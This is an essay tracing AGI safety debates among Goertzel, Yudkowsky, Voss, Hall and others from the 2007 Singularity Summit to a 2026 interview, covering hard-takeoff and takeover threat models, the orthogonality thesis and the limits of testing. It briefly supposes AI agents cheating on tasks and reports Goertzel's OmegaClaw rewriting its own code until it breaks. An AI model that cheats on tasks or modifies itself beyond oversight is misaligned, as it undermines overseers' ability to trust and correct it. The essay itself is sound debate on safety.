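Goertzel's job as the institute's director of research was to oversee its research division, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*.

The dates of Goertzel's post are unclear, and none of these sources gives a starting date. The wiki page *Ben Goertzel* puts the post in 2008, when the institute and Novamente were funding OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Goertzel had started. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography written between the 2008 and 2009 AGI conferences, lists the post as current. By mid-2011 his own biography, reproduced in LittleSis' *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Advisor) at Singularity*, called him an adviser.

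The arrangement puzzled some of the institute's followers. In January 2010, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion thread *Advice for AI makers* asked how the institute could talk anyone out of building an AGI when Goertzel, whom the commenter still called its research director, had been helping a friend build an AI at Xiamen University.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

By 2012 Goertzel had a much fuller account of safety. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) start from the view that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI, though developers can make one more likely. They doubt that friendliness can be proved, for three reasons. A proof would probably need big advances in mathematics. It would need a formal definition of friendliness, and philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings,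 it would also need a formal description of the physical world.

Four of their nine proposals concern the AI itself. Developers should give it the capacity for ethical knowledge, teach it in stages, give it stable goals, and keep the early rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. Three concern the people and other AIs around it: linking it to the "global brain" of people and computers thinking together, encouraging people with opposed views to work towards consensus, and creating a community of AGIs that support each other. In the last two, they advise researchers to develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together, and to do so sooner rather than later.

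In their teaching proposals, Goertzel and Pitt connect different kinds of memory with different kinds of moral understanding. An AI could reason from principles, compare a situation with earlier ones, pick up another person's feelings, or do the right thing out of habit. A morally mature mind would balance all of these. Lessons have to come in the right order, because an AGI that hasn't learned to share with its peers won't benefit from a lecture on the abstract nature of justice. Teachers should explain their rewards and reproaches, and should follow their own rules where the AI can see them. If it catches them breaking one, it can ask why, and may learn something subtle about human ethics.

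Goertzel and Pitt recommend giving the AI a few explicit top goals, from which it works out its own subgoals. They abandon the child as a model for goals because people drop their goals, pursue contradictory ones and often abuse power when they get it, so a very powerful AI with human motivation would be risky. An AI without parents or a human body also wouldn't develop like a child.

Five years after the summit, most of OpenCog's safety measures were still only planned. Goertzel and Pitt intended to give its goal system an initial bias towards seeking a teacher's approval. This plan is open to Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard about the swarm of tiny speakers. The characters Goertzel and Pitt were already running in virtual worlds had drives for energy, certainty and company, which they say they had not chosen to promote friendliness.

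Goertzel and Pitt had a safety reason for their advice to hurry. They feared that as technical infrastructure accumulated, people who cared little about ethics would be able to rush ahead by brute force. Yudkowsky feared that cheaper computing would have the same effect. He concluded that the theory of friendliness was urgent, while Goertzel and Pitt thought it was urgent to have a functioning AGI too.

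### Hall's conscience

J. Storrs Hall, who was not one of the builders, took the idea of teaching morality further in his talk at the summit. He began with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and noted that Asimov's point was that the laws were inadequate. To show that fixed rules go out of date, Hall asked the audience to imagine applying the Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, to the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. An AI with access to its own source code could also change its rules. He suggested giving AIs something like a conscience, which lets people extend moral rules to unforeseen situations.

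Bailey, who gives this account of the talk, points out that the Code did cover fraud. A herdsman who misreported the natural increase of a flock had to pay the owner ten times the loss. The example supports Hall's argument, because someone with a conscience can see that a dishonest accountant resembles a dishonest herdsman, while a machine that follows the text will apply the rule only to sheep and cattle.

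Hall's objection to rules also applies to a conscience. An AI that can edit its rules can presumably edit its conscience, so his proposal needs a reason for the AI to keep it.

Hibbard had already described how such a conscience might develop. Schoon (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes him as saying that babies first love their mothers for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and that learning then connects these to a rich set of values about her. Hibbard expected the same of any truly intelligent AI. Schoon asked why this would happen at all, and why in the right way and for the right reasons. This is hard to answer for anyone who wants to rear an AI, because teachers see only its behaviour unless they can also inspect its internal workings.

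The choice of teachers matters too. Hibbard wanted them to be well-adjusted people, publicly monitored and screened like people who control major weapons. Novamente's pets would have learned from anyone who owned one.

Hall also proposed making the AI's source code public, a safeguard that didn't depend on the AI's character. He repeated a remark by the economist Robin Hanson that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Hall credited this partly to transparency, such as required outside audits. The comparison is limited because a corporation needs human employees and is limited by how fast they think.

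Goertzel and Pitt also leaned towards openness, because outsiders can find flaws in public code and a secretive elite may be untrustworthy. They admitted that a malicious group could adapt the code. So far terrorists had rarely managed to turn public knowledge into advanced technology, but Goertzel and Pitt didn't claim to know how long that would last.

### Voss and the benefits of AGI

Voss's company, Adaptive A.I., aimed to develop a highly adaptive, general-purpose AI engine. Bailey reports that Voss's summit talk concentrated on the benefits. Voss said such an engine would cut costs, improve products, raise living standards everywhere and even eliminate poverty in developing countries. He asked the audience to imagine AIs equivalent to 100,000 PhD scientists working on ageing around the clock. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would match about 420,000 scientists on a 40-hour week,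 although experiments on ageing would still take time. This is the strongest part of his case, because if AGI could cure the diseases of old age, many people would die during each year that caution delayed it.

Voss also expected AGI to improve people morally, since everyone could have a very intelligent assistant to guide their choices. An assistant could help with the many bad decisions that come from ignorance, for example by telling Yudkowsky's Fred where the diamond is. But it has to be honest and want Fred to get the diamond, so the benefit Voss expected depends on someone having made the assistant friendly. Bailey worried instead about whether he could really ignore the suggestions of something so much more intelligent than himself.

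Voss (2006) predicted that powerful AGI would arrive long before any significant improvement of human intelligence, so people would need AGI to upgrade themselves. He thought the legal debate would be about restricting AGI rather than protecting it, and that the law would be largely ineffective. Goertzel and Pitt later gave a reason to agree, saying they knew of no test that could separate early AGI from ordinary useful software clearly enough for a government to ban one and allow the other. As an alternative to law, Voss described a core group of advisers at his company who were trying to think ahead and guide the technology as well as they could, which leaves the company to judge its own project.

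Voss's disagreement with the Singularity Institute went back at least to 2003. The institute had published guidelines on Friendly AI, and in the email debate about them Schoon summarised Yudkowsky's position as being that people should not try to build a mind at all unless they can ensure that it will handle its own values competently. Schoon wrote that Voss and Goertzel held opposing views. He doesn't give their reasons, and he sided with Yudkowsky, so his summary is limited evidence of what Voss's critique was. He suspected that everyone in the debate accepted the need to work on friendliness and that they disagreed about when to do it. In his view, the answer depended on how cautious people wanted to be and how seriously they took the possibility of a hard takeoff.

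## Where the two sides parted, and what has happened since

The written accounts of the summit's panels record very little argument about safety. When Adams, Pell and Wallach took questions, someone asked whether people should give machines rights. According to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, Pell answered that robots will have rights when they claim them, and that people are hypocritical about such things, since they eat animals. Voss and Omohundro had more to disagree about, because Voss had promised that machines would end poverty, while Omohundro expected those machines to compete with humans for resources. Omohundro linked to the audio of their panel three weeks later, but Bailey's account contrasts only their talks.

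The plainest challenge to Yudkowsky came from Hughes, who spoke just before him and then joined him on a panel. Hughes complained that singularity enthusiasts admit an apocalypse is possible but still want to go full speed ahead, trusting that a Friendly AI will descend like Jesus with a host of angels. He called this a millennialist bias, after the religious belief in a coming perfect age. People who worry about nuclear war work on arms control and diplomacy, he argued, and people who worry about AI should do similar work rather than rely on "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab. His complaint about speed fits Goertzel much better than Yudkowsky, who wanted AGI projects to stop until they knew how to build a safe AGI.

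In a 2026 interview, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel recalls that years earlier Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's first AI company, and gave a talk about why its staff should stop their work. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky worried less about extinction in those days because he thought that he alone knew how to build a benevolent superintelligence. The two eventually shared a summit panel, "Narrow and General Intelligence", in 2010, and MIRI lists an audio recording of it.

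### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Goertzel set out his disagreement in the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET republished. He had recently blogged about OpenCog, and many readers had commented that they hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He says OpenCog was the only work he directed as the institute's director of research.

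The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the involuntary end of the human race. Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he constructed one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this plausible but wasn't convinced, because a mind that understands the world broadly might also come to feel connected to other beings.
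- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them. He doubted this, since human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it. He thought one was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual.
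- A hard takeoff that starts from an unproven design will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist. He had no strong opinion on the probability and expected it to depend on features of the AGI that experiments would reveal.

He accepted that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true, but his answer on fragile values partly misses Yudkowsky's worry. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI copies only ten human values out of hundreds. The copy is wrong from the start, so the AI can do great harm even if its values never drift. Human values may have survived so much change because the people who changed some of them still shared all the others.

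Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute had shown only that disaster was possible, not that it was likely. Someone who put the chance at one in ten would still have a strong reason to hold back, but Goertzel argued that holding back also kills people. When a reader compared building AGI without certainty about its safety to committing the Holocaust, Goertzel replied that anyone who holds back from beneficial AGI over speculative worries is "killing my grandma", whom advanced AI could have helped to cure. So the dispute is partly about how to weigh deaths that are certain against an extinction whose probability nobody knows.

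He also doubted that provable safety was feasible. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which physicists keep revising. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any general intelligence with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

He recommended much the same plan as in 2004, which was to study early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" like the earlier Singularity Steward. The plan depends heavily on his view that the path is gradual, because it would be reckless if a hard takeoff could start from one of the toddlers.

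### The replies

The economist Robin Hanson responded on his blog with *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If it could, he thought a provably friendly design was unlikely to restrain it, especially one from a small and secretive team. He did expect machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy suddenly, and he thought competition would produce creatures whose values differ from ours. He found that tolerable because our values already differ from our ancestors'.

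In the comments, one reader argued that an AI couldn't keep a goal like making paperclips because it would realise the goal was arbitrary. Another answered that even a pocket calculator's goal is separate from its problem-solving, and that people could scale up the problem-solving without changing the goal. As with Gandhi and the pill, the AI's existing goal would give it no reason to change that goal.

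Goertzel met the same argument in January 2012, in a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), the two agree that AGI will probably arrive this century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good outcome will take careful effort. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, an intelligent system could want anything, even to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Yet Goertzel felt that this was somehow a stupid goal, out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that it's stupid only by the standards of someone with different goals. He was right under Goertzel's definition. Goertzel said he would like a better definition but didn't have one yet.

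By 2026 Goertzel had a stronger reply. He told Shapira that the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is "dishonest and misleading", though probably true in principle. He said the important question is which combinations are likely when people build a mind out of their own goals and culture. As an analogy, he said that a random child wouldn't love him, but his own children aren't random because he raised them. This is a good objection to the premise about random minds, but it doesn't address the case of a designer who means well and gets the goal slightly wrong.

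The 2012 dialogue was also about whether theory can guide practice. Muehlhauser wanted to reason from probability and decision theory. Goertzel pointed out that a well-known argument for probability theory requires a mind to reach the same estimate by every possible route, which takes unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that if a real AGI is close enough to it, researchers can work out a lot about its behaviour before anyone builds it.

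Goertzel later tried the theoretical route himself, and said he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of what happens to a system's goals when it modifies itself. He convinced himself that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate, but only once it was well above human level and could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't prove this for a system barely as intelligent as a human. He added that MIRI's theorists had run into much the same problem, with elegant results about nearly unlimited computing power that revealed little about realistic machines.

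This is a reason to doubt that theory can settle everything, but it's also awkward for Goertzel, because the systems he can't prove anything about are the ones people will build first. He also tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence that starts out nasty would become kind. In 2004 he had been more hopeful that minds with many different starting points would converge on good values. If they don't, a great deal depends on getting the first values right, as Yudkowsky had argued.

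Most AGI researchers stayed out of the debate. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, wrote that Yudkowsky's approach had gone uncriticised because the field ignored it, not because it was beyond dispute. Yudkowsky expected little from the field. In a 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he says he never had much hope that he could approach an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and hand it results that would make its AI safe. He thought its developers would have needed to care far more about safety from the beginning than he saw in any AI project. He could imagine reusing parts of an existing AI in a Friendly one, but he doubted that anyone could add friendliness to a finished system.

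### Do taught values hold?

In the same discussion, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky whether a Friendly AI could safely include a vision module that was a trained neural network, if nobody understood exactly how it worked inside. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with that if the module supplied only knowledge, but he was nervous about letting a learned component control how the AI modified itself.

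Almost every part of today's language models is learned, including the part that chooses what to do. The models learn human ideas from huge amounts of text, and developers then shape their behaviour with feedback. Yudkowsky did not anticipate this in his theory, nor did the builders in their proposals for artificial childhoods. Goertzel told Shapira that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI would reach human abilities.

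In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, also asked whether statistical tests could show that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky replied that if you have drawn from a barrel 1,000 times without a failure, and the next draw comes from the same barrel, he would trust the chance of failure to be under one in 1,000. But 10,000 trials in simulation followed by one in the real world aren't draws from the same barrel. A superintelligence would face conditions that no earlier test had covered.

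Suppose researchers gave two AI agents the same tasks, and one cheated on half of them while the other cheated on 1 percent. That gap would suggest that training doesn't inevitably produce cheating, which would support Goertzel, and researchers could discover this only by studying real systems. But even the better agent would cheat on about ten of every 1,000 similar tasks, and Yudkowsky's barrel is a reason not to assume the same rate for very different tasks.

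Experiments can also lead to remedies, as Goertzel hoped when he proposed to study early systems. But researchers can test a remedy only on failures they can already measure, and Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard was about a failure that doesn't appear until the AI is powerful.

Goertzel's own agents already misbehave. His OmegaClaw system combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to its user. He told Shapira that it sometimes edits itself until it no longer works, or misunderstands a request and does the wrong thing. His team responded by having it try changes on a clone first. They had not yet given it the compassionate goals he was planning.

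Goertzel still compares the task to bringing up children, and says that raising a child to be loving is "not that hard". Shapira objected that much of a child's compassion may be innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is innate, and said that designers would have to give an AI the right kind of motivation before raising it. Designers would therefore still have to solve much of the problem, though he considers it no harder than other major feats of engineering.

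### How fast is takeoff?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky are closer on how fast an AGI would improve than the 2010 essay suggests. Goertzel now expects the first human-level AGI's abilities to increase massively within six to twelve months, and a system far beyond humans a year or two after that. He thinks such an AGI could make itself ten or even a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its software. His only reason for expecting this to take months instead of a week is that the AGI might be careful about altering itself, as a person would be about operating on their own brain.

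He worries most about this interval, when the AIs would be about as intelligent as people and governments or companies would be trying to use them for their own ends. If the American and Chinese governments each had one, he fears that the two AIs would have to compete to modify themselves faster, which would remove the caution he is counting on. He wants a decentralised network with no single owner, because he trusts many competing groups more than a few heads of state. In 2010 he was already more afraid of nasty people with early AGIs than of a hard takeoff.

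Part of his evidence is that language models are already good at mathematics, programming and engineering. These skills could speed up AI research even before anyone builds human-level AGI.

Suppose AI did half of all research work in no time and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast. This would be a big gain but far from an explosion, because the remaining work would limit the speed. At 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast as it did originally, and at 99 percent a hundred times, so a steady rise in automation can produce a sudden rise in speed near the end. This arithmetic is compatible with Goertzel's prediction of a gradual path up to human level, and also with the rapid growth that he and Yudkowsky expect afterwards. It doesn't show whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

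### The forecasts and the projects

Voss made the boldest forecast at the summit. Bailey quotes him as saying that AIs would "almost certainly" arrive within ten years, and "quite likely" within five. The ten-year deadline passed in September 2017, and his forecast was wrong. Kurzweil's deadline, "before 2030," has not yet passed.

Goertzel's "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity" came with the condition "If We Really, Really Try". The nine years ended in 2016, and Goertzel told Shapira that humanity didn't really try until ChatGPT shocked the people who control the money. This is a fair point about resources, but it makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong. If the nine years started with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they would end in 2031. He now expects human-level AGI in 2029, give or take a few years, and thinks it will need other methods alongside language models.

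Yudkowsky was more cautious about dates. He appeared on a late-night radio programme about a week before the summit. Coast to Coast AM's summary, *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity*, reports that he doubted claims that powerful AI would arrive between 2020 and 2030, because people didn't understand the human mind well enough to build it. (It also says he expected such AIs to be ethical, presumably omitting his condition that someone solve friendliness first.) His doubts about the date have held up poorly, because developers have built language models that can write essays, do mathematics and control robots without first working out how the mind does these things. This fits his 2004 warning that more computing power would let people succeed by trial and error with less understanding.

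Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, reports that Joshua Blue, Adams's project at IBM, was already on hold when he spoke. IBM didn't think it worth continuing until better models, more realistic virtual worlds and better processing systems were available. Adams said that even with full funding, he would rather wait for suitable hardware.

Novamente's code lasted longer, because OpenCog grew out of it. According to IEET's copy of Goertzel's essay, the Singularity Institute's support for OpenCog faded after a change of leadership. Since 2017, Goertzel has developed AGI software at SingularityNET, a blockchain project. He and his colleagues are now rebuilding about two decades of prototypes on a new framework called Hyperon. The virtual pets were supposed to learn from their owners, but OmegaClaw gets much of its ability from a language model that another developer trained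 on data from the internet.

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic, and his recent book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel rejects its message and accuses Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure optimisation, separate from the experience and social life that shape real minds. When Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent", because he thinks nobody can rationally estimate it. Goertzel also told Shapira that he would use a dial that made every AI research group twice as fast, since he expects to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway.
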